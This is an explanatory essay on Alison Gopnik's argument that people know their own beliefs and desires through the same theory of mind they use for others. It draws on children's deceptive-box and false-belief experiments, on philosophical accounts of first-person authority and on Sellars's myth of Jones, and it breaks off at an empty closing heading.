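# Gopnik's argument against privileged self-knowledge, and what it means for humans and machines

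## What is first-person authority, and which mental states does it cover?

First-person authority is the special standing that people normally give to someone's sincere statements about their own mind. Suppose a man comes home without the milk and says, "I thought the shop was open." His family may ask why he didn't look up the opening hours, but they don't ask how he knows what he thought. If his sister had said it for him, they could fairly ask how she knew, and she would have to give evidence, such as that he took a shopping bag or said he'd be back in five minutes.

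Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about what, if anything, justifies this difference in treatment. In *How we know our minds*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik (1993) argued from experiments with young children that people know their own beliefs and desires in much the same way as they know other people's, and that the feeling of knowing their own directly is an illusion. Whether that threatens first-person authority depends on what the authority is and which mental states are being considered.

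### States that are about something

An *intentional state* is a mental state that is about something. The man's belief was about the shop, and his desire was about milk. *Intentionality* is the property of being about something. The word misleads people because in everyday English "intentional" means "on purpose". The belief that Paris is the capital of France has intentionality because it is about Paris, even though holding it doesn't commit anyone to doing anything. An *intention* is a commitment to do something, such as to post a letter on the way home. It is also an intentional state, because it is about posting the letter. The full title of Gopnik's paper ends with the words "first-person knowledge of intentionality", which covers knowledge of one's beliefs and desires as well as of what one plans to do.

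Different mental states can have the same content. For example, a person can believe that it will be sunny tomorrow or want it to be sunny tomorrow. In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich (2004) distinguish beliefs from desires by what causes them and what they do. Perception causes some beliefs, and inference from earlier beliefs causes others. Some desires, such as thirst and hunger, come from systems that monitor the body, while practical reasoning produces others as steps towards a further goal. So to report an intentional state correctly, a person has to get both its content and its kind right.

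According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), many philosophers hold that how a sensation such as a pain or an itch appears to a person is what it really is. If so, there is little room for mistakes about it. But on the standard view of desire that the entry describes, wanting lemonade consists partly in being disposed to go to the refrigerator if one believes there is lemonade in it, and to feel happy at the prospect of drinking some. It's hard to see how introspection could reveal what one *would* do and feel. One can therefore consistently accept direct knowledge of pain and deny direct knowledge of desire.

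(Even pain is open to dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* recounts an example from the philosopher Paul Churchland, in which torturers press a hot iron briefly to a spy's back nineteen times and then secretly switch to an ice cube. Churchland suggests that the spy, expecting pain, will at first mistake the cold for it.)

Gopnik's thesis covers intentional states, not sensations. The philosopher Donald Davidson also set pains aside when he wrote about first-person authority in two essays of the 1980s. Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, which contains both essays, also noted that authority varies in degree among the remaining states. A woman who says she has noticed that the house is on fire has special authority on whether she believes it is, none on whether it is, and mixed authority on how the fire caused her belief. Authority over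 intentions is also mixed. Whether someone intends to lock the door by turning the key depends on a desire to lock it, a belief about what the key will do, and the right causal link from these to a desire to turn it. The person has direct authority about the desire and the belief, but less about the link.

### Four claims in one

People who say that we have first-person authority may have any of these in mind:

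1. A person's sincere statements about his or her own current mental states are usually right.
2. The person needs no evidence for them.
3. The person arrives at them by a route that nobody else can take.
4. The person cannot be wrong about them.

They are easy to mistake for one another, and most confusion in this area comes from treating an argument for one as an argument for the rest.

People can usually be right about their own minds without having a special way of knowing them. Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher whom Davidson takes as the sturdiest sceptic on this question, thought that John Doe finds out about himself in the same ways as he finds out about Richard Roe. Doe just has more opportunity to observe himself, because he is always around. Ryle compared him to a wife who is no longer startled by the turns of her husband's conversation, as she was when they were engaged. On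 this view, the man without the milk is an expert on himself, and his family has good reason to believe him, but others could in principle acquire the same kind of expertise.

*Privileged access*, in the strict sense, is a way of knowing one's own states that no observer has, however much anyone tells the observer. Ryle denied that anyone has it. A woman who lives alone knows better than her neighbours what she had for breakfast, but this isn't privileged access, because a camera in her kitchen would remove her advantage. If she had privileged access to her beliefs, she would still have a way of knowing them that her neighbours lacked, however many cameras they installed. Many philosophers use the phrase more loosely, for any respect in which people know their own minds better than anyone else does.

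The claim about evidence has much everyday support. If a friend says that she is thinking about lunch, it would be absurd to reply, "How do you know that?", as the philosopher William Alston pointed out (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But it doesn't follow that she is right. People also offer hunches about horse races without evidence, and Davidson remarks that claims without evidence are not generally more likely to be correct than claims with it. She may also have made an inference so quickly and automatically that she has no evidence to cite, and Gopnik's argument relies on this possibility.

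A special way of knowing your own mind doesn't guarantee that you're right about it. If people had an inner faculty that scanned only their own beliefs, it could still be wrong, as eyesight sometimes is.

That leaves the claim that error is impossible. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, found that philosophers had used a handful of words almost interchangeably for several different ideas, and he gave each idea its own definition. In all of them "cannot" stands for a logical impossibility:

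- *Infallibility*: a person cannot believe that she is in a mental state without knowing that she is in it.
- *Omniscience*: she cannot be in the state without knowing that she is.
- *Indubitability*: when she believes that she is in the state, nobody can have any grounds for doubting that she knows it.
- *Incorrigibility*: when she believes it, nobody else can show that she is mistaken.

Indubitability is weaker than infallibility, and incorrigibility is weaker still, since it allows other people grounds to doubt a person's beliefs about her own mind as long as those grounds fall short of proof. Infallibility is also different from omniscience, because a person whose beliefs about her own mind were all true might still have desires she had no beliefs about.

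Few philosophers now defend infallibility or omniscience for all mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple example of why. Kate's therapist wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother, and Kate believes him. She now has a false belief about her own attitude, and she doesn't know that she trusts her mother. A defender of infallibility can reply that Kate took someone's word for it, and that the doctrine was only meant for beliefs that come from *introspection*. Here, introspection means whatever process yields judgements about one's own current mental states, whether or not that process is direct.

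Alston's own example is harder to dismiss in this way. An overprotective mother keeps her daughter out of society so that the girl won't grow into a rival. She sincerely denies this motive and says she only wants to protect her daughter from harm. Nobody has told her to think this. If such cases are possible, and Alston thought they at least seem so, she has a desire she doesn't know about and credits herself with a motive she lacks, at least to the extent she supposes. Other people have reason to doubt her account and might be able to show that it is false. So all four of the strong doctrines look doubtful for desires and beliefs.

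The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives David Armstrong's version of a more abstract objection, which holds that it makes no sense to speak of success where failure is logically impossible, so an infallible person would not have knowledge of her mind in any ordinary sense. This seems less convincing than the example of the overprotective mother, because it depends on a contestable view of what knowledge is. Some philosophers still defend a limited infallibility about belief. They argue that taking oneself to believe something can be part of what makes it true that one believes it.

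One could even accept first-person authority without accepting that people have special knowledge of their own minds. Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, defines authority roughly as being owed a special sort of deference when stating what one's current mental states are, and treats self-knowledge as a separate phenomenon. Philosophers sometimes attribute to Wittgenstein the view that this deference is a rule of conversation. On this view, someone who answers "I believe it's raining" with "no, you don't" has misunderstood the rule, regardless of what the speaker knows.

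### From certainty to presumption

The traditional view was much bolder. In the second of his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes imagines a powerful deceiver who makes him wrong about everything outside his mind. He may not really be seeing light or hearing noise, he says, but it certainly *seems* to him that he is, and "that cannot be false". He also includes doubting, affirming and desiring to know more among the things he can't be deceived about, so his claim isn't limited to sensations. Locke, in his *Essay* of 1689, held that nobody can conceive of a greater certainty than that an idea in his mind is as he perceives it to be. He thought we know our minds' operations by observing them through something so like the senses that it might be called "internal Sense".

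Descartes was more careful about self-knowledge than his reputation suggests. In a 1644 work quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that people perceive their sensations, emotions and appetites clearly only if they take great care to judge no more than what the perception strictly contains, and he called this rule very difficult to follow. According to Nichols and Stich, he and Locke both believed that we know our own minds quite differently from how we know other minds.

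Davidson kept the distinction between self-knowledge and knowledge of other minds, but gave up the claim that self-knowledge is certain. When a speaker says that he has a belief, a desire or an intention, we presume that he is not mistaken. We do not presume this when he describes the beliefs and desires of others. The presumption can fail, because people deceive themselves and evidence available to others can show that they are wrong about their own attitudes. But it is harder to lose than the trust we place in a good eyewitness. An eyewitness who turns out to be short-sighted or prejudiced loses that trust, while a person who was wrong about his own beliefs still speaks about them with special authority afterwards.

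Davidson's main complaint was that philosophers had described this asymmetry without explaining it. He thought it was closer to a puzzle. We say that someone else believes Ras Dashan to be the highest mountain in Ethiopia on the basis of what that person says and does, but we say it of ourselves on no evidence at all. Normally, if two expressions depend on quite different evidence, we conclude that they mean different things. Anyone who credits people with a special way of knowing their own minds therefore has to explain why we should think "believes" means the same in both cases. Ryle didn't have to, because he held that the evidence is of the same sort in both cases, and Gopnik's position has the same advantage. Davidson replied to Ryle that the asymmetry obviously exists, and he looked for its source in the different relations that a speaker and a listener have to the speaker's words.

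He also limited the authority to the present tense. When the man without the milk says "I *thought* the shop was open," he is talking about the past and might misremember. In practice, people trust such a remark almost as fully as a present-tense one when only minutes have passed. The difference still matters because Gopnik's evidence comes from children who reported mental states that they had been in moments before.

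### Theory of mind and false belief

Psychologists came to the subject by asking how people understand each other. A *theory of mind* is the knowledge or ability that people use to attribute mental states and to predict behaviour from them. People can have one without being able to state it. Nichols and Stich illustrate it with a woman who wants ice cream and thinks that the corner shop is the closest place to get some. An onlooker who has worked out both facts can predict that she will go there. Nichols and Stich call working out what she wants and thinks *detecting*, and using it to predict what she will do *reasoning*. First-person authority concerns detecting, because the dispute is over how the woman herself knows that she wants ice cream.

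The most studied part of this ability is the understanding of *false belief*, the idea that a person can be wrong about the world and act on that mistake. In the best-known example, Sally leaves a ball in a basket, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. When Sally wants her ball, an adult expects her to go to the basket. Psychologists focus on false beliefs because true ones are a poor test. If the ball had stayed in the basket, a child could predict where Sally would go just by knowing where the ball was, without considering what Sally believed.

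According to an essay in Boston Review, two-year-olds do not understand why Sally goes to the basket. The essay says they think the mind has direct access to the way the world is, so they do not understand that someone can merely believe something. This limitation, it says, also applies to their own past beliefs.

The man who says "I thought the shop was open" is attributing a false belief to himself. To understand what he is saying, he needs the concept of a belief that can be false, the same concept he needs to attribute a false belief to Sally. Both sides can accept this. A defender of privileged access will say that he applies the concept to something he knows directly, just as a person needs the concept of red to report a red patch but still simply sees the patch. Gopnik's answer is that the concept belongs to a theory, which the man applies to himself as he would to Sally. Neither his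 family's trust in him nor his own sense of just knowing can show which view is right, because both would be the same either way. That depends on the process by which people come to know what they believe, want or intend.

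## What do young children get wrong about their own minds?

Gopnik's argument starts from mistakes that three-year-olds make about their own beliefs. A typical three-year-old says that a box contains sweets, sees that it contains pencils, and a few seconds later says that she thought it contained pencils when she first saw it. No adult would make this mistake. Adults report their own beliefs so easily that it's hard to learn anything about the process by watching them, so three-year-olds are more useful to study.

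### One session with a tube of sweets

Psychologists call the test that produces this mistake the *deceptive-box task*, or the unexpected-contents task. It uses a familiar container with something unexpected inside. In Britain this is often a tube of Smarties, a brand of sugar-coated chocolates. *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999) describes how a session goes. The experimenter shows a child the tube and asks, "What is in here?" The child says "Smarties". The experimenter suggests having a look, opens the tube and tilts it to show pencils inside. The child usually says "pencils" without prompting. The experimenter then puts the pencils back, closes the tube and asks, "When I first showed you this tube what did you think was in here?"

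A child sees a Smarties tube and says there are Smarties inside. The experimenter shows her that it holds pencils, then asks what she thought was in the tube before it was opened. An adult would say "Smarties", but according to Barreau and Morton, 70% of three-year-olds say "pencils". These children answer less than ten seconds after saying "Smarties" aloud. Other researchers have claimed that asking what the child *said* was in the tube, instead of what she thought, makes no difference.

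The *self question* is about the child's own earlier belief, and the *other question* is about what someone who hasn't seen inside the box will think. Gopnik and another psychologist, Janet Astington, asked both in a 1988 experiment with a candy box full of pencils. According to Nichols and Stich, the other question was "What will Nicky think is in the box?" and the self question was "When you first saw the box, before we opened it ..." Adults answer "candy" to both questions, but three-year-olds tend to answer "pencils" to both.

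Nicky is in much the same position as Sally with her ball, so it's no surprise that children who fail with Sally fail with Nicky. The mistake about themselves is stranger. They don't have to work out what another person could know. They only have to report a belief that they had a moment ago, and there's little doubt that they had it, because they told the experimenter. If people know their own beliefs directly, this ought to be easy. (The question is about the past, however, so one can ask whether the children have simply forgotten. Psychologists have argued about that at length.)

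### Which question is harder?

The task goes back to Josef Perner, Susan Leekam and Heinz Wimmer, who investigated why three-year-olds fail tests like Sally's in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987). They hypothesized that children of that age lack the concept of a false belief, and tested this against more mundane explanations. The children might lose track of the story, they might not see why a character would expect an object to stay where he left it, or they might take "Where will he look?" to mean "Where *should* he look?"

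The early experiments gave little support to any of these explanations, according to the thesis *Interpersonal influences on young children's understanding of mind*, which reviews them. Many of the younger children remembered the facts of the story and still got the character's belief wrong. Spelling out what the character expected didn't help, nor did asking what he would think instead of where he would look. Perner and his colleagues concluded that children come to understand false belief between the ages of three and four.

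The deceptive box test strengthens this conclusion because it involves almost no story. Critics had complained that tests like Sally's make a child follow a long narrative and work out what a puppet could have seen. In the box test, the child goes through the whole episode herself, including the mistake.

Gopnik and Astington used two deceptive objects, a Smarties box with a pencil in it and a sponge that looked like a rock. The psychologist John Flavell and his colleagues had used the sponge earlier. The children looked at the "rock" and then touched and squeezed it. Gopnik and Astington asked the children what they had thought it was when they first saw it, and what another child would think it was. They also asked what it looked like and what it really was, to test whether the children could distinguish appearance from reality.

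Most of the three-year-olds got the self question wrong, but very few of the five-year-olds did. The three-year-olds also did worse than the older children on the other question and on appearance and reality. Nichols and Stich report that the children's answers to the self and other questions were significantly correlated. A child who was wrong about what Nicky would think was more likely to be wrong about what she herself had thought, and the link was too strong to put down to chance. This is better evidence for Gopnik than the fact that children improve on both questions at about the same age, since children also learn to hop on one foot and to use scissors during these years, and that doesn't show that the two skills depend on the same knowledge.

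Young children's difficulty telling appearance from reality seems related to their difficulty with false beliefs. Moll and Tomasello (2011) cite Gopnik and Astington's experiment as one of those in which children who did well on appearance–reality questions also tended to do well on false-belief questions. They add that other researchers used extensive games to try to teach three-year-olds the difference between "looks like" and "really is", but it didn't help much.

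The two experiments gave opposite results on a point that matters for Gopnik's thesis. Sobel (2023) points out in *Growing out of your own mind* that the children Perner and his colleagues tested did better on the question about their own belief than on the one about another person's, while the children Gopnik and Astington tested did better on the question about another person's. Someone who believes in privileged access would expect the first result, since the child has had the belief in question and has only heard about Nicky. The second result is awkward for that view, but Gopnik's own theory doesn't quite predict it either. If a child uses the same theory to answer both questions, and that theory doesn't allow for false beliefs, the questions should be about equally hard.

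The wording probably doesn't explain the difference. According to Sobel, Perner and his colleagues asked, "But what did you think was in here?" A child could more easily take that to be about the present than Gopnik and Astington's question, which included the words "before we opened it". Yet the children in Gopnik and Astington's study were the ones who found the self question harder. A simpler explanation is that one or both differences were due to chance. When Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson pooled more than fifty studies in 2001, they found no significant difference overall, although Sobel's larger analyses have since found a difference that changes direction with age.

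Other people's mistakes may also help children understand their own. Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024) suggest that children may first realise they can be wrong when their peers disagree with them. This is a conjecture, but it would fit Gopnik's view that we know ourselves partly through what we have learned about others.

### What the children get right

Gopnik and Astington's explanation was that three-year-olds change their beliefs when they learn something new but don't understand that beliefs change. A child who sees the pencils updates her belief about the box without realizing it.

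Some mental states, such as pretending, don't have to match the world. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone hasn't made a mistake about the banana, and she can stop pretending without discovering anything. So a child who doesn't understand how beliefs can fail to fit the world should still be able to report what she was pretending a minute ago. Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter tested this prediction in 1991. They put children into one mental state, changed it, and asked what the original state had been.

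To test *pretence*, they asked a child to pretend that an empty glass had orange juice in it. They then turned the glass over and asked her to pretend it now had hot chocolate in it. Finally, they asked what she had pretended was in it the first time. Three-year-olds answered almost perfectly.

For *mental images*, children closed their eyes and thought of a blue dog, then closed them again and thought of a red balloon. Over 80% of the three-year-olds correctly said which they had thought of first, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

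Three-year-olds also did well at reporting their own past *perceptions*. These tasks resembled an earlier test of what children know about other people's perceptions, which used a piece of cardboard with a rabbit on one side and a turtle on the other. A child who sees the turtle has to say what the person facing her sees. Even children of two and a half can do this.

*Desires* were harder. In one task the experimenters went to a daycare centre just before snack time and asked a child whether she was hungry. She said yes and ate as much as she wanted. They then asked whether she had been hungry before the snack. On the desire tasks, 30–40% of the three-year-olds said that they had been in their present state all along, so that a child who was now full claimed not to have been hungry in the first place. (Hunger is a slightly unfortunate example, because the word covers an empty feeling in the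 stomach as well as a wish to eat, and Gopnik's thesis isn't about sensations.)

Children had the most trouble reporting their past beliefs. According to the abstract of Gopnik and Slaughter's paper, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, desires and intentions were only slightly easier. Four-year-olds could generally report every kind of state.

In all their mistakes about beliefs and desires, the children describe the past state as if it had been the same as the present one. A child who now knows about the pencils says she always thought there were pencils, and a child who is now full says he was never hungry. But the same children can recall an earlier state correctly when the question is about pretending. They answered "orange juice" even though hot chocolate was the more recent pretence.

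*Interpersonal influences on young children's understanding of mind* offers an explanation for why children find pretence so much easier to report than belief. A child can report a pretence without thinking about how it relates to the world, but to report a false belief she has to understand that she took the world to be one way when it was another. Desires fall in between. When a child's desire for a snack changes, the snack stays as nice as it was and only her attitude to it is different. That seems to be easier to understand than a false belief, but harder than pretence.

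### Knowing without knowing how

Children can also know a fact, and say so, while being wrong about how they learned it. Gopnik and Peter Graf showed this in 1988, and Daniela O'Neill and Gopnik followed it up in 1991. Some children saw what was in a drawer, some were told by an adult, and some inferred it from a simple clue. The experimenters checked that each child knew the contents and then asked, "How do you know?"

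Four-year-olds tended to answer correctly, while three-year-olds tended to fail, often saying, for instance, that they had seen the object when someone had told them about it. In 1992 O'Neill and colleagues found similar errors when they asked children how another person knew what was in a drawer.

Surprisingly, a child can be wrong about whether she saw something or heard about it only moments earlier. But Nichols and Stich object that such mistakes have no bearing on whether people know their own beliefs directly, because the child is right about what she believes and wrong only about where the belief came from. That is a question about causes, and they agree with Gopnik that people need a theory to answer such questions. Davidson made a similar concession in his example of the house on fire. So anyone who holds that we have direct access to our beliefs, but not to their origins, can accept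 the results of the drawer experiments.

The perception tasks show that three-year-olds can report what they saw, and they can also report what they now know. But they don't seem to understand how the two are connected. That would also make the deceptive box baffling to them. To see why anyone would think it had sweets in it, a child has to understand that people form beliefs from what they have seen and can be misled by it.

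### The pattern across mental states

The psychologists Gopnik and Meltzoff (1994), in *Minds, bodies and persons*, put these results next to what was known about children's understanding of other people. Their table, which Nichols and Stich reproduce, gives the age at which children begin to succeed with each kind of state:

| Difficulty | Mental state | In other people | In oneself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
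| Easy | Pretence | Before 3 | Before 3 |
| Easy | Imagination | Before 3 | Before 3 |
| Easy | Perception (what someone can see) | Before 3 | Before 3 |
| Intermediate | Desire | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| Difficult | Sources of belief | After 4 | After 4 |
| Difficult | False belief | After 4 | After 4 |

The two columns are identical, and Gopnik and Meltzoff took this to show that both come from the same theory. They were especially struck that desire was in the middle of both.

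Their argument depends on this pattern because any one of the mistakes is easy to explain away. Reluctance to admit they were wrong might explain why three-year-olds say "pencils", but not why some misreported their hunger before a snack, which didn't involve being wrong about anything. Questions that begin "When I first asked you" may confuse them, but the question about the orange juice began the same way. Forgetting is harder to rule out, but it would have to affect past beliefs and not past pretences. Even if one of these explanations worked for the children's mistakes about themselves, it wouldn't explain their matching mistakes about Nicky. On Gopnik's theory, the whole pattern has a single explanation, which is that a child can attribute a kind of mental state to anyone, herself included, once her theory of mind includes it.

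Nichols and Stich accept this reasoning. They think that people detect their own beliefs and desires without using a theory, so they have no general reason to expect the two columns to match. They say that a real and extensive match would be a major challenge to their view, because they would need a separate explanation for each row. But they reply that most of the apparent matches turn out, on inspection, not to be real.

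They seem to be right that some rows are weak evidence. The three easy rows show that children under three can do certain things for themselves and for others, but neither side can explain why the abilities that concern other people appear so early. Both sides also expect children to do about as well for themselves as for others on sources of belief. That leaves the rows on desire and false belief to help decide between the two sides.

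The desire row has a serious flaw. It contains the result that Gopnik and Meltzoff found most striking, but that result compares two tasks that have little in common. The entry for other people comes from an experiment by Flavell and colleagues in which a child watched someone called Ellie taste a cookie and make a disgusted face. The experimenter then asked, "Does Ellie think it is a yummy tasting cookie?" The question is about what Ellie thinks, and Flavell's group described it as a test of beliefs about value. The entry for the self comes from asking a child who has just eaten whether she was hungry earlier. Nichols and Stich propose a fairer comparison, in which a child who is full watches another child start on a snack and says whether the other child is hungry.

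Young children may also find pretence harder to understand in other people than in themselves. In a 1997 experiment by Rosen and colleagues, children watched television characters who sat on a bench and pretended to be on an aeroplane. When asked whether the characters were thinking about being on an aeroplane or about sitting on a bench, 90% of the three-year-olds chose the bench. Gopnik and Slaughter's three-year-olds had almost no trouble with their own pretences. The tasks aren't an exact match, as Nichols and Stich admit, but the difference in results is very large.

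Lillard and Flavell (1992) tested three-year-olds' understanding of several mental states with the same tasks. The children understood that desires can differ from reality before they understood this about pretence, and they understood it about belief last. In Gopnik and Meltzoff's table, pretence comes before desire. Belief is the hardest in both, so that part of the pattern seems reliable, but the order of the other states may depend on how the experimenter asks.

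False belief is therefore the strongest row, since Gopnik and Astington asked the same children closely matched questions and found that the answers were correlated. The best evidence against Gopnik's argument also comes from matched questions. In 1988 Wimmer and colleagues let some children look into a box, kept others from looking, and asked each child whether she knew what was in it. Three-year-olds did quite well. They did significantly worse when the experimenters then asked, in almost the same words, whether another child who had or hadn't looked knew what was in the box.

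Much younger children may also have some sense of their own ignorance. Helming and colleagues describe an experiment in which 20-month-olds gave up and asked an adult for help when they found a memory task too hard. A toddler could do this just because she was stuck, without thinking about her own mind, so it is weaker evidence than the answers of Wimmer's three-year-olds. Those children could tell whether they themselves knew something before they could reliably tell whether someone else did. Gopnik and Meltzoff's table has no row for knowledge and ignorance.

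## How does Gopnik get from children's mistakes to adult self-knowledge?

The children in these experiments were mostly three or four, and they were wrong about what they had thought or wanted a few moments earlier. Gopnik's conclusion is about adults, and about what they think and want now. Her argument in *How we know our minds* goes roughly like this:

1. Many three-year-olds misreport beliefs and desires that they had only moments before.
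2. They make similar mistakes about other people's beliefs and desires.
3. Both kinds of mistake become much rarer at about the age of four.
4. The best explanation is that children have one theory of mind, which they apply to themselves as well as to others, and that this theory changes at about four.
5. Adults use a descendant of the four-year-old's theory.
6. So adults also know their own beliefs and desires by applying a theory, and their impression of knowing them directly is an illusion.

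The evidence for the first three claims is fairly good for false belief and shakier for desire. The rest is interpretation. The journal Behavioral and Brain Sciences published the article in 1993, alongside one by the philosopher Alvin Goldman and commentaries from other researchers. Many of them objected that the children's trouble came from how they process information, not from what they understand about minds. Gopnik replied that this didn't worry her much, partly because the commentators all had different explanations, so there was no obvious alternative to hers. That's a fair point, but one of those explanations could still be right.

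### What makes it a theory?

Gopnik worked out her idea of a theory with Henry Wellman, and they mean the word literally. A theory explains what people can observe by postulating things they can't. It links these things by laws, or at least by reliable generalisations, and people revise it when the evidence goes against it. Gregor Mendel, for example, never saw a gene, but he postulated hereditary factors to explain why round and wrinkled peas turned up in certain proportions, and he proposed rules for how plants pass these factors on.

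Everyday psychology looks similar. Nobody can see Anna's belief that the bus leaves at nine or her desire to catch it. But people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want, so together her belief and desire explain why she is running down the road at two minutes to nine. The theory can also make wrong predictions. A child who expects people to look for things where the things actually are will sometimes see them look somewhere else, which gives her a reason to revise her theory of how minds work.

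Gopnik and Wellman also hold that people interpret evidence using their theories, and may ignore an observation that doesn't fit. The three-year-old has excellent evidence about what she thought, because she said "Smarties" aloud a few seconds ago. On Gopnik's account, she disregards it because her theory doesn't allow for a belief that doesn't match the contents of the tube.

All this assumes that beliefs are real mental states, which a theory can describe correctly or incorrectly. Gopnik defended that assumption against three objections in *How to understand beliefs* (1995). Radu Bogdan thought that talk of beliefs is a technique that evolved for dealing with other members of our species, and Jaap van Brakel thought that beliefs are the result of interpretation. Greve and Buchner proposed that beliefs exist only in people who have the concept of belief. Their proposal would undermine Gopnik's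 argument, because a child without the concept would have had no belief to misreport. But it's hard to accept that a child who reaches into a Smarties tube for a sweet doesn't believe there are sweets in it. Gopnik allowed that "belief" could be used in any of these ways, but she was asking about the states that make people act as they do.

Other psychologists and philosophers use the word "theory" more loosely. Stich and Nichols (1998), in *Theory Theory To The Max*, a review of a book by Gopnik and Meltzoff, distinguish several ways in which theory theories differ. For example, Nichols and Stich explain elsewhere that Jerry Fodor and Alan Leslie think of the theory of mind as a body of knowledge in a *module*, a part of the mind that does one specialised job. If such a module matured at about four, as teeth come through at a certain age, and children used it on themselves as well as on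 others, they would still make the same mistakes about both and outgrow them at the same time. So the deceptive-box results can't show that children *learn* their theory from evidence.

Bishop and Downes (2002), in *The theory theory thrice over*, also criticise the comparison with science itself. They object that it is unclear whether children are supposed to resemble individual scientists, an idealised "Superscientist", or science as a social institution, and they argue that the comparison fails in each case. This is a problem for Gopnik's general account of how children learn, but much less of a problem for her claim about self-knowledge, which requires only that people apply a single body of knowledge to everyone, including themselves.

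### The change at four

Gopnik describes children as shifting, at about four, to a *representational* model of the mind. A representation, such as a map, shows the world as being a certain way, whether or not it is that way. If the council demolishes a bridge, last year's map still shows it, and a driver who trusts the map will try to cross there.

Three-year-olds seem to treat thinking as direct contact with the facts, so they can't make sense of someone believing there are sweets where there are none. By four or five, most children understand that thoughts represent the world, much as a map does, and can be out of date.

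A single change of this kind would improve children's answers to several questions at once. A child who thinks of beliefs as maps can see that Nicky's belief about the box is wrong, that her own was wrong until someone tipped out the pencils, and why people might mistake a sponge for a rock.

But children may understand false belief long before they are four. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016), in *Psychological reasoning in infancy*, review two decades of research on how infants infer the mental states behind people's actions. In the best-known experiment, by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon in 2005, 15-month-olds watched a woman put a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box while she couldn't see it. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box that held the toy than when she reached into the one where she had left it, as if they had expected her to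 look in the wrong box.

If infants have the concept of a false belief, then children don't acquire it at four, and something else must cause three-year-olds' mistakes. Perhaps they find it hard to answer a question about a belief when the facts come readily to mind. That difficulty would affect questions about Nicky and about themselves equally, so it would explain the matching mistakes without any theory about how people know their own minds.

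It's not clear that this rescues privileged access, though. If three-year-olds had both the concept of belief and a direct view of their own beliefs, they should find the self question easy, yet they still get it wrong. The infant results are also less secure than they once looked. Some laboratories have had trouble repeating them, and infants' longer looks may have simpler explanations than an understanding of belief.

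### Jones and the invention of thoughts

An earlier version of Gopnik's idea appears in a 1956 essay by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Nichols and Stich credit him with being the first to propose that people use a theory to understand both others and themselves. Sellars presented the proposal as a myth about our ancestors.

The people in the myth can talk about rocks, rain and each other's behaviour, and they can say what a person's words mean, but they have no words for inner thoughts. One of them, a genius called Jones, notices that his neighbours behave intelligently even when they aren't speaking. For example, a man who smells rain may silently bring in the washing. Jones proposes that at such moments something happens inside people that has meaning, as speech does, but involves no sound and no hidden tongue. He also proposes that when people do speak, their words are the last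 stage of this process. He calls these inner episodes "thoughts", and he postulates them without ever having observed one, as a physicist might postulate molecules.

Jones then teaches the theory to his neighbours. Tom watches Dick hurry out to the washing line and concludes, "Dick is thinking that it will rain." Dick can look at his own behaviour and conclude the same about himself. Jones also trains Dick, approving when Dick says "I'm thinking that it will rain" and his behaviour supports it, and frowning when his behaviour doesn't. Eventually Dick can say what he is thinking, quite reliably, without watching what he does. At that point the people in the story start to talk about each person's privileged access to his own thoughts.

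Sellars told this story to show that people could have got the idea of a thought without finding it by looking inward, not to describe what actually happened. Gopnik's account of childhood is similar, but in hers every child does what Jones did.

However, the end of the story doesn't support her conclusion. The concept of a thought came from a theory, but once Dick has been trained, he can say what he is thinking without inferring it, while Tom still has to watch him to find out. So even if children get the concept of belief by building a theory, it doesn't follow that they, or the adults they become, have to use the theory as a premise every time they say what they believe.

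The philosopher Martin Davies (1994) makes a similar point in discussing an argument by P. F. Strawson. The words "believes that penguins waddle" express the same concept whether a woman says them of herself or of her sister, even though, as Davidson also stressed, she needs evidence only in her sister's case. Strawson also held that a person can ascribe beliefs to herself only if she can ascribe them to others.

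If Strawson was right about this, another explanation for why the two abilities appear together is that both depend on the concept of belief. A child will do badly at both until she has the concept, even if she then applies it to herself without inference. Gopnik can reasonably answer that nobody asked the child to classify her earlier belief as false. She only had to say "Smarties", and if she could see what she had believed, the word should have been available to her, as "orange juice" was when the question was about pretending. A defender of direct access can reply that she had to understand the question first. To a child who thinks that beliefs always match the facts, "What did you think was in the tube?" may sound much like "What was in the tube?"

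### Why it feels like seeing

Gopnik also has to explain why hardly anyone feels that they are applying a theory to themselves. She suggests that the sense of direct perception "may be analogous" to what happens to experts.

According to *Forming Impressions*, a philosophical study of expertise, radiologists can reliably tell that an x-ray image is abnormal without going over its details. Chess masters think of strong moves immediately. The study argues that expertise changes visual experience as well as speed, so that when an expert birdwatcher looks at an American robin, her experience itself presents the bird *as* an American robin. A beginner sees something brown with a reddish breast and looks it up in a field guide.

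By adulthood, everyone has had decades of practice at working out what they believe and want. If this makes them experts on themselves, as birdwatchers are experts on birds, a woman who wants lemonade will feel that she just notices wanting it, even if she inferred it.

So the feeling of directness doesn't prove privileged access. But the analogy doesn't show that self-knowledge is indirect either, since some things that feel direct are direct. Gopnik can use the analogy to explain the feeling away if she has other evidence that the feeling misleads people, and that evidence has to come from the children's mistakes.

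An expert radiologist may still infer that something is wrong with the lung, but too quickly to notice. Or years of practice may have changed her visual system so that it now responds to abnormal images as such, without any inference. If so, she has learned to see the problem, and Sellars's Dick is like her. Gopnik's word "illusion" fits her impression of just seeing it only if she is still making the inference. One could look for a hidden inference by planting misleading evidence. A person who infers her own attitudes from what she does should sometimes misreport them after someone tricks her about what she has done.

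The analogy is imperfect in other ways too. A birdwatcher can usually remember being a beginner, and if someone asks her how she knows a bird is a robin, she can point to its breast. Nobody remembers having to work out what he wanted for breakfast, though perhaps this isn't surprising, since few people remember much from before the age of four. Most people also can't point to anything when asked how they know that they believe Paris is in France. A bigger problem is that adults have had decades of practice with other people's minds as well. They do sometimes seem just to see that a friend is bored, but they rarely seem to see what she believes about the height of a mountain. If practice makes inference feel like perception, Gopnik needs to explain why it does this so much more for people's knowledge of their own minds than for their knowledge of other people's.

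### Gopnik's two concessions

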